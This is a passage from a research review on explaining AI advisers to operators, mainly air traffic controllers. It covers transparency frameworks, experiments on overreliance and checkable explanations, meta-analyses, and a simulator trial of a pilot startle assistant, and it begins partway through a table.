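| 3 | After the swap, the third aircraft departs at 14:09 and the second at 14:11. Taxi times could be wrong by a minute | The same forecast. The current order would stand if the slot expired at 14:11 or later |

SAT puts the goal at level 1, as part of what the agent is doing, while SAFE-AI puts it at level 2, because a goal helps to explain an action. If a designer leaves out level 2 in urgent situations, a SAFE-AI display would omit both the adviser's goal and its reasoning, whereas a SAT display would still show the goal.

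The more useful difference is at level 3, where SAFE-AI includes counterfactuals, or statements about what would have to change for the result to be different. The controller can tell from the line about a slot at 14:11 or later exactly which fact the swap depends on. If she knows the slot has moved to 14:30, she can see there is no reason to swap.

SAFE-AI gives less support to keeping all this on the screen. Its levels determine what information to present, but Sanneman and Shah let workload determine when and how often to present it. They warn that a person busy with other tasks may miss an explanation or take in only part of it. A designer could therefore follow SAFE-AI and still hide some of the table until the controller asks for it.

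### What the National Academies would display

The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), another chapter of the same report, separates real-time "display transparency" from backward-looking explainability, much as Bernard and colleagues do. In fast work, the committee expects decisions to depend mainly on display transparency. Explanations would mostly help with later decisions, by improving the operator's mental model (her general understanding of how the system behaves). When the operator has time to read an explanation before deciding, both could affect the decision.

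The committee also compiled a table, drawn from earlier research, of the information that a transparent system needs to provide. It covers:

- the system's current state and mode
- its purpose, plans and progress
- the data it is using and the reasons for its behaviour
- its capabilities and limits, and how it might err
- its confidence, and the uncertainty in its data and predictions
- what it will do next and what is likely to result
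- in a team, who is doing which task

Most of these items would also appear in a good layered explanation. The committee chose them from published frameworks, which shows that researchers consider them important but not that displaying each one improves decisions. The committee found that transparency experiments used widely varying information and called for research into which items are most valuable in real time.

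It also supports continuous display because some systems keep learning. If a system changes after the controller's training, her mental model becomes out of date without her knowing. Showing what the system is doing now would help make up for that.

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion about fast work. The committee cites Miller (2021) for the view that people in demanding military operations will be too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as they go. They would have to learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. Both sides agree that attention is scarce, but they disagree about whether a well-designed display demands little enough of it for operators to use during the work, which experiments can test.

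### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the best-known test of the SAT levels. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer. For each mission, an AI agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first level gave basic information about the plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added uncertainty. In three of the eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's advice wrong.

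Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, according to the National Academies. Adding information about its uncertainty increased correct rejection by a further 14% but correct acceptance by only 2%. Participants did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload.

These results are encouraging for the tower because participants had to catch advice that conflicted with facts from elsewhere, as a controller would have to catch a swap based on an old slot time. However, an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight gives people good reason to check its advice, and no tower would use an adviser with that record.

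In a larger experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles by travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Weather and other conditions affected these figures. The adviser was right 75% of the time, and participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other vehicle. In half the missions they saw only the importance the adviser had assigned to each factor. In the other half they also saw its calculations and the projected effect of the conditions on both options.

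With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They may have decided faster because the display showed them things they would otherwise have had to work out, such as how rain would affect each vehicle. Chen and colleagues had predicted this reduction in effort, although they also expected extra information to add to the workload.

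Half the participants also saw a label that said whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels did not improve accuracy overall. When confidence was lower, people rejected more of both the bad advice and the good. The paper describes a similar problem in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on advice about aircraft icing. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow it blindly than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

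Displaying an AI adviser's limits seems to work better when it gives the operator something to check. A controller who reads "slot time ten minutes old" knows which fact to confirm, whereas "low confidence" only gives her a reason to be suspicious.

Two studies further narrow the conditions under which transparency helps. According to *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. AI advisers meet this condition because they always make a recommendation. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that greater transparency made participants more accurate only if they scored higher on a measure of attention. Air traffic control selects people partly for their ability to manage attention, so controllers might benefit more than average, although a tired controller at the end of a night shift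 might benefit less.

### What the reviews found

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a summary by the developers of SAT, reports that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an outside review of five studies, found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding still more information made it worse in some studies. Response time and reported workload did not seem to change.

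Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, which is surprising given the theory behind the model. In that study, showing reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, however, adding uncertainty did the most to help people reject bad advice. An item's effect evidently depends on how the designer presents it and what else is on the screen.

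Later reviews had more studies to draw on. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 review in which Wickens and colleagues examined 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for the problems people have when automation does most of the work. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews as evidence that transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing decisions or adding to workload, including *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) and *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024).

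Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies, conducted at the University of Toronto, was less favourable. She could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, and an average can hide good and bad displays that cancel each other out. But designers cannot assume that a display will help just because it contains all three SAT levels.

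### Agreeing more without checking more

An operator who sees the AI's reasoning all day may accept its advice more readily, whether or not the advice is right, as some experiments have found. In two earlier studies by Tatasciore and colleagues, reviewed in the 2024 paper, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad but also made them more inclined to agree. Most of that improvement came from accepting more good advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent displays rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

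Operators' overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations and 75 are right. With a basic display, operators accept 60 of the good ones and reject 15 of the bad ones, so they respond correctly 75 times. With a transparent display, they accept 68 of the good ones and still reject 15 of the bad ones, so they respond correctly 83 times. But with either display they accept ten bad recommendations, and those are the errors that matter most in a tower.

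Supporters can fairly reply that Mercado and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with correct rejection rising at every level of transparency. They can also fairly say that people are partly right to agree with a better-explained adviser, since most of its advice is good. The trust ratings are harder to defend as evidence of success. Participants trusted Mercado and colleagues' agent more as transparency increased, even though it was wrong equally often at every level. They may have trusted it too little at first, but the rise in trust alone does not show whether they did, so rejection of bad advice is the better measure.

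A 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, also described in the 2024 paper, produced the most worrying result for the tower. Participants knew in advance how reliable the adviser was. Transparency helped them reject bad advice when reliability was low but not when it was high, perhaps because they then saw little reason to study the display. An adviser good enough for daily use in a tower would be in the high-reliability group. The continuous display would show the controller the old slot time, but after months of correct advice she might no longer look at the display.

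### Clutter and workload

Supporters of transparency accept that a display containing everything the National Academies list would be hard to use. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues in which a graphic display of uncertainty helped people judge a situation, but adding projected flight paths did not make them significantly more accurate. The National Academies recommend that designers tailor displays to each role and let people switch on information about other roles when they need it. A tower controller would then see slots and runway times and could leave the supervisor's statistics hidden.

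Most of the experiments suggest that a moderate amount of extra information takes little extra effort to use, but the National Academies cite a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues in which information about uncertainty increased workload. The laboratory tasks were also simpler than a controller's job. The students in the 2024 experiment had up to 25 seconds for a decision and no radio calls to answer or runway to watch. A display that adds no workload under those conditions might add some in a busy tower.

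A few well-chosen signals may be most useful when people are busiest. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which colours showed how reliable each source of information was, and older information counted as less reliable. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who could see the colours than among those who could not. For the tower adviser, a slot time that turns yellow after five minutes and red after ten would take up no extra space.

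### Common ground with layered explanations

Supporters of transparency and supporters of layering want much the same information to be available, but they mean different things by "levels". HAIKU's levels, like the six military layers they draw on, mainly add detail. Each SAT level contains a different kind of information, so a designer could write a short and a long version of each. For the reasoning level, the short version might be "third aircraft would miss slot", and the long version might include the taxi-time estimates behind it.

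Both sides also accept that long explanations belong in quiet periods or after the event. The remaining dispute is whether a controller under pressure should choose what she sees by asking for it, as with layering, or see what the designer chose in advance, as with continuous transparency.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether it helps to let people choose the level of transparency. Greater transparency made people more accurate, but letting them choose the level brought no further gain over a fixed setting. If controllers behave the same way, the case for giving them the choice must rest on other benefits, such as a less crowded screen.

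A designer can combine the two approaches by always showing the few facts most likely to expose a bad recommendation and providing the rest on request. In the tower, the adviser's current aim and the age of the slot time would stay on the screen, and the taxi-time calculation would be one click away. Records of past errors could help the designer decide which facts to show all the time.

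## The case that explanations rarely improve decisions

Layered explanations and continuous displays both rest on the assumption that a controller who knows more about a recommendation will judge it better. Some researchers doubt this. In several experiments, people who saw explanations followed an AI adviser more often, and sometimes rated it as more useful, but made no better decisions.

These sceptics judge an explanation by whether people accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad. A controller who receives a recommended swap can accept it, check it, or work out the order herself. The sceptics argue that an explanation improves her decision only if it makes checking quicker. If checking the explanation takes as long as planning the sequence from scratch, she gains nothing by reading it, and on a busy day she will probably just accept the swap.

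### What makes advice cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the argument with a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through. Given only this report, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, she can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses no walls confirms the report, but one that crosses a wall doesn't disprove it, because another route may exist.

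The same kind of explanation can be easy to check in one task and useless in another. Suppose an AI system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words may be what led the system to its classification, but the reader can find the mistake only by reading the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

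Feature-importance explanations show how much each input counted towards an AI's output. A tower controller can easily check a slot time, but she can't use the radar or the radio to check a chart showing that the slot time contributed 40% to the recommendation.

A recommended order is harder to check than a route through a maze because the controller also has to judge whether it is better than the alternatives. Fok and Weld discuss a maze with three exits, where the system has to name the nearest one. They expect that drawing only the route to that exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest route to each of the three would. Similarly, the controller would need to see what happens to both aircraft under the old order as well as the new one.

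Fok and Weld also think faithfulness matters less than many researchers assume, at least for a single decision. An explanation that had no part in producing the answer can still help if the controller can use it to confirm that the answer is right. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI system can do.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In five cases, the explanation let people check the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the 24 cases where it didn't, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three people did equally well without the explanation. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known, so the table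 illustrates their theory but isn't a strong test of it.

### How more acceptance can lower accuracy

An explanation that persuades people to follow advice without helping them check it can make decisions worse. In an invented example, an adviser gives a controller 100 recommendations, each either to swap two aircraft or to keep their current order, and 80 are right. The controller would choose correctly 82 times working alone, but only 80 times if the explanations persuaded them to accept every recommendation.

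| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted (out of 80) | 74 | 77 |
| Bad recommendations rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Total recommendations accepted | 82 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 81 |

Without explanations, the controller and the adviser together are 86% accurate, better than either alone. With explanations, the controller accepts 11 more recommendations, and their joint accuracy falls to 81%, slightly below her own.

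Even explanations that aren't misleading can cause this loss. When she had no explanations, she rejected 18 recommendations, 12 of which were bad. If explanations persuaded her to accept some of those 18 at random, she would on average accept two bad recommendations for every good one. Random persuasion like this lowers accuracy whenever a person's rejections are right more often than wrong.

If the adviser were much more accurate, the same persuasion would look like a success. Suppose the adviser is right 95 times out of 100. Without explanations, the controller accepts 80 of the 95 good recommendations and rejects three of the five bad ones, so she is right 83 times. With explanations, she accepts 90 good ones and rejects one bad one, so she is right 91 times. Her accuracy rises by eight percentage points, although she now catches only one of the adviser's errors instead of three.

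### The experiment by Bansal and colleagues

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected that in many published successes the explanations seemed to help people, but the AI would have done better alone. In one earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI and its explanations 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Some online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time and people in a pilot study 67%. Each condition had around 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers. Those classifying reviews could earn the largest bonuses only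 by being more accurate than the AI.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the most influential words or a phrase chosen by an expert. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument adapted from a preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the answer brought them to 88%, not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant improvement over the answer and confidence alone, even when an expert had written them.

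The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried to counter the second effect by also giving the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with those low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone who distrusts an answer still has to find the right one.

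The book reviews were an exception, which shows that explanations don't always persuade people to accept the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations improved accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert version of the adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Yet the expert version did not measurably improve accuracy.

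### What the meta-analyses found

Any single experiment may be unusual, so researchers have also pooled results across many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, such as language models, and uses AI agents to find and read the papers. Both report differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

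| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse (171 results) |
| Effect of explanations | No significant difference on either comparison | Larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.002) |

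On average, in both analyses, AI help improved people's performance, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either partner alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

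Comparing the controller and adviser together with whichever of them does better alone may be too strict a test for a tower. The controller remains responsible for the runway, so the adviser cannot be left to work alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it is appropriate to compare the team with the person alone where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They add that a person may be worth keeping because she can prevent rare but very serious errors, even if she lowers average accuracy. On this view, the meta-analyses support giving controllers advice but do not settle whether to explain it.

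In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with explanations and those without, and suggested that researchers might wish to put less emphasis on explanations. But because the experiments varied widely, this result does not show that explanations never matter. Checkable explanations may have helped in a few experiments while persuasive ones did harm in others, and the analysis included too few experiments to detect such combinations of factors.

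The 2026 result is more favourable. People improved more over their unaided performance when generative AI gave explanations, which counts against the broad claim that explanations make no difference. A plausible reason is that a language model can show the steps of a calculation or quote a source, which people can check more easily than a feature-importance chart.

However, if explanations simply made people accept more advice from a strong AI, we would also expect a larger gain over the person alone, as in the invented case of the adviser that is right 95 times out of 100. The paper reports no corresponding gain from explanations over the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Their checks on the AI agents'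 work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that persuasion is still a problem with language models. Participants saw an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a language model. Those who saw explanations relied on the predictions more, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Those given the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide. The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory here too, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found with older AI.

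*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a useful way to separate the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. Researchers show participants the prediction first, measure its effect, and then add the explanation. The paper concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that evaluations should measure how well people recover from AI errors as well as how confident they feel. The evidence as of 2026 therefore supports a narrower sceptical claim than the 2024 meta-analysis seemed to. Explanations can accompany better performance, but little evidence still shows that they generally help people catch an adviser's mistakes.

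### When explanations did reduce overreliance

The best evidence that explanations can help people catch mistakes comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who follow wrong advice have often weighed the work of checking it against the benefit of being right, and decided that checking wasn't worthwhile.

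Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI recommended the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance on the 10-by-10 mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on the 25-by-25 mazes, where they had expected it to help. On the 50-by-50 mazes, which took real effort to solve, people who saw the route accepted less of the wrong advice and were more accurate overall.

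Later studies varied the effort needed to read the explanation and the reward for a correct answer. In some conditions, the researchers replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace onto the maze. In others, they made it easier to see where the route crossed a wall. Overreliance fell further when the explanation took less effort to check, and it also fell when people earned more money for correct answers.

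Sceptics can accept all of this. Fok and Weld include the maze experiment among their five successes, and according to both papers, whether an explanation helps depends on how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly disagree with researchers who see overreliance as an unavoidable feature of human thinking.

The maze task also favours explanations more than most work does. The simulated explanations always contained a visible error when the AI was wrong, whereas a real adviser can give a consistent explanation based on an outdated slot time. Swapping two aircraft may be closer to a small maze for an experienced controller, since she can judge the order almost as quickly as she can read an explanation of it. Reordering 15 aircraft after a runway closure is closer to a large maze, so she would gain more from an explanation, provided the designer could find one that was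 quick to check.

Mercado and colleagues' unmanned-vehicle experiment may fit the same pattern, since participants could compare the agent's reasoning with what they knew from elsewhere.

### Whether the experiments tested the right explanations

Defenders of operational explainability often reply that these experiments gave the wrong explanations to the wrong people. They have a good case about the explanations. Eighteen of the 29 results in Fok and Weld's table come from feature-importance explanations, but none of the five successes do. The table is much stronger evidence against feature-importance explanations than against explanations in general.

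*Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) argues that such charts were made for people who validate and audit models. In its example, an AI system recommends changing a patient's medication and gives scores such as +0.12 for age and −0.08 for blood pressure, but a nurse needs to know why the change makes clinical sense for this patient. Simkute's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), reviews research and similarly concludes that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task.

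Explanations in professional language would not necessarily improve decisions. Meske and colleagues propose that generative AI should answer "Why does this make sense?" and should, where appropriate, give plausibility in context priority over an exact match with the algorithm. They base the proposal on theory, fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts. These methods can reveal what people want but not whether they would catch more errors. A fluent clinical argument for the wrong dose might be harder to reject than a row of scores. Written arguments also failed to help in some of the studies in Fok and Weld's table, including on the law school questions.

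The objection about participants has mixed support. Most of Bansal and colleagues' participants had no special knowledge of the subject, and no one's safety depended on their answers. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. The 2024 analysis, which included studies of doctors and students as well as online workers, found no significant difference between types of participant. Professionals have more knowledge to check an explanation against, so the results may understate how much a good explanation could help a controller. The results do not show that controllers would use one, and simulator trials with pilots and controllers are better evidence of whether they would.

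### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

If explaining a recommendation tends to make people agree with it, a designer could leave out the recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called his approach evaluative AI. The person forms hypotheses, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. For example, a doctor considering whether a mole is melanoma or a harmless growth would see the evidence on both possibilities but no verdict.

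Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a measure called the weight of evidence. It compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

weight of evidence = log [P(observation if true) / P(observation if false)]

Suppose a pattern appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other moles. The ratio is 4, which gives a weight of +2 with logarithms to base 2. If a second feature appears in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other moles, the ratio is 1/4 and the weight is −2. If the two features are independent, their weights can be added. The sum is zero, so finding both features doesn't change the doctor's estimate of the probability of melanoma. She can see why, and she can check the mole for each feature.

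In experiments, Le and colleagues compared giving people evidence for and against hypotheses with giving them a recommendation or only an explanation. People who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people who received a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to images of possible skin cancers and offers the software to other researchers.

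A controller who has planned her own order has a hypothesis to test. The adviser could show that her order makes the third aircraft miss its slot by one minute but avoids a late change for two taxiing crews. But weighing those points takes longer than accepting or rejecting a swap. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better in some settings, such as making decisions at scale.

### Making people decide first

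A less drastic change is to keep the recommendation but delay it. Designers can ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, or make them wait for its explanation. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing because they push people to think before they agree. Fok and Weld cite evidence that people who see an explanation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it.

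Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these devices. People accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted correct advice less often. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so people who would have to use the devices all day may resist them.

Forcing also takes time. A tower adviser could ask for the controller's order before each swap, but in a busy hour she would have to enter a plan 20 times. Designers might reserve the question for unusual or high-stakes decisions and for training, where a delay does no harm.

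### Showing how often the adviser has been right

Fok and Weld point out that knowing an adviser's overall success rate cannot produce complementary performance, in which a person and an adviser together do better than either alone. If an adviser is right 90% of the time and a controller 85%, a controller who knows only these rates does best by always following the adviser, and the pair will then be right 90% of the time. To improve on that, she needs to know when the adviser tends to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which works well in most conditions but can go wrong in snow, where an experienced photographer learns to override it.

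A record broken down by situation would give the controller that kind of knowledge on her first day. It might show that the adviser's swaps have been right 97% of the time overall but only 70% of the time within five minutes of a slot change. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions in a 2023 study, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example. In every task, participants saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

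| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The combined figures show that an adviser with the same accuracy can be valuable to a person in one task and do better alone in another. They do not isolate the effect of the descriptions.

Records are statistically weak in the situations where people need them most. If the adviser has handled 20 departures in fog without a mistake, its true error rate in fog could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The record also loses value whenever the manufacturer updates the model.

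Fok and Weld question how researchers judge reliance. Suppose an adviser is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time. If she follows the adviser when it is wrong, most studies count this as overreliance, although she chose sensibly. Fok and Weld would judge her strategy by the results she could have expected beforehand. This standard is fairer to a controller whose supervisor reviews a bad swap, but the supervisor still needs to count the errors that got through, because they affect the aircraft.

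### Building advisers from simple parts

A designer can also avoid the need for many explanations by making the system easy to follow. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one large AI system with many small ones, called primitives. Each does a single limited job that the operator can understand. The operator sets the priorities and decides which primitives to use, rather than only approving or rejecting finished plans.

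Their example comes from railway traffic control. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it bundles several actions and trade-offs. "Identify trains affected by the disruption at location X during time window Y" is better because its inputs are named and a dispatcher can state its rule in one sentence: include every train due to cross that section in that period. If a train is missing from the list, she can look up its route and find out why.

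Dettling and colleagues find such units by breaking the dispatcher's work down into goals, tasks and subtasks. They start with the smallest subtasks and rate each on whether its purpose is clear, whether a person can follow how it works, and whether it is a sensible size to combine with others. If a subtask fails, they move up a level and try again. A unit that is too large brings back the original problem, while hundreds of tiny ones would overwhelm the dispatcher.

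In the tower, one primitive could list the aircraft about to lose their slots, another could estimate taxi times, and a third could calculate the effect of any order the controller entered. She would choose the order herself, so she might miss a better sequence that an optimiser would have found, and she would have more work in a busy period. Simple parts can also produce surprising results when combined, which is why Dettling and colleagues want primitives without hidden side effects.

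Nobody has yet tested these primitives, because the 2026 paper presents only a method. Research on simpler models gives limited encouragement, since Fok and Weld report that people have not made significantly better decisions with models that are readable by design than with explanations added to opaque ones. The evidence for dividing the work is stronger. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, whether compared with the person alone (p = 0.005) or with the better partner (p = 0.031). These results are as exploratory as the one on explanations, but they include the comparison on which explanations have no reported gain.

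## What operators can use in routine work, under high workload and in emergencies

A tower controller can use far more explanation from an AI adviser in a quiet hour than in the evening rush. Several things change between the two, and they don't always change together, so a single scale from calm to urgent is too simple.

### Time, workload, familiarity and authority

The time available is how long the operator has before a decision loses its value, and workload is how much else needs her attention in the meantime. A controller who has ten seconds to accept a swap, with nothing else to attend to, needs a short explanation. A controller who has three minutes to plan a runway change, but is on the radio for most of that time, could use a longer one if she could read it in pieces.

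Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, also discuss stress, which can start when people merely expect to run short of time. People under stress consider fewer alternatives and stick more firmly to their first choice, so a few extra seconds won't necessarily make a controller consider the case against her plan. The review also describes a common model of decision-making in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold and then act. Time pressure may lower that threshold. A controller may therefore decide before she reads past the headline, which is another reason to put warnings about old data there.

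A controller in a familiar situation usually knows what she would do, so the explanation only needs to give the reason for doing something else. In an unfamiliar situation, she needs more explanation but has less knowledge to check it against. Pilots facing an unusual situation tend to fall back on patterns they have seen before, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of simulator research by Gillen. An explanation can help by stating how the current situation differs from those patterns.

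The AI's authority determines what happens if the operator doesn't read its explanation. If the AI can only recommend, the operator may miss some good advice, but if it can act unless the operator stops it, the action goes ahead. Designers often give an AI more authority because operators are busy, so explanations can be more necessary when operators are less likely to read them.

### The first half-minute after a shock

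HAIKU's startle assistant, FOCUS, supports a pilot flying alone after a sudden event such as a lightning strike. Startle usually disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds, according to Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Research cited by Gillen gives an upper limit of 30 seconds after a strong startle.

The assistant in *FOCUS* (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) follows the pilot's gaze with an eye tracker. It keeps a score for each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude. The score drops while the pilot looks elsewhere, at a rate that depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. When the score falls below a threshold, a coloured box appears around the instrument, and a more urgent box follows if the score keeps falling. The box disappears when the pilot looks at the instrument. The cockpit lights also brighten and fade to guide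 the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrates like a slow heartbeat.

The explanation is on a separate screen beside the pilot. The screen shows the pilot's heart rate, which helps explain why the assistant switched itself on, and a score for how well the pilot is keeping up with the instruments.

Five professional pilots tried FOCUS in an Airbus A320 simulator after about 20 minutes of training. All five flew an approach in which a lightning strike disconnected the automation. Three also flew a take-off in which loose cargo shifted and pitched the nose up. The researchers recorded the pilots' heart, skin and muscle activity, filmed their faces, and used questionnaires and interviews. Pilots rated the lightning strike 7.0 out of 10 for startle and 7.6 for surprise, compared with 3.7 and 5 for the cargo shift.

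The pilots hardly used the explanation screen because they were busy controlling the aircraft. One watched his heart rate on it at first but stopped once the assistant's support began, and the others said they never looked at it during the exercises. The boxes around the instruments did better, with an average rating of 3.85 out of 5. One pilot noticed a change in speed only when a box drew his attention to it.

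A pilot can check a box at a glance by reading the instrument inside it, so although the box gives no reason, it resembles the checkable explanations that Fok and Weld recommend. The boxes failed when there were too many of them. The eye tracker sometimes didn't register that a pilot was looking at the heading or at the aircraft's alignment with the runway, so the red boxes stayed on. Pilots found the display overwhelming and weren't sure where to look first. Limiting the display to one or two boxes would probably help more than a message explaining the tracking fault, which would give pilots one more thing to read.

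The pilots nevertheless said they understood what the assistant was doing and why. They had probably learned this from the demonstration and the training flight, which EASA calls latent explainability. When an event leaves no time to read, most of the explanation may have to be given beforehand, in training. The assistant then has to behave in an emergency as it did in training.

*Airline pilots’ perceived operational benefit of a startle and surprise management method* reports interviews with ten airline pilots who had learned a method for managing their own startle. They felt an urge to "act" and often used only the steps they found helpful. They gave priority to checking on their colleague and working out what was happening. Pilots who skip parts of a method they have learned are unlikely to stop and read an unfamiliar screen.

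A researcher played the part of the startle detector, so the trial could not show how pilots would react if the software switched itself on by mistake. Explanation might matter more then, because pilots would have good reason to ask why it had come on. The pilots in the trial were unsure whether FOCUS reduced the harmful effects of startle. Kirwan is more positive, writing that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly in two simulations, but he gives only this general result.

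### Short messages when people are busy

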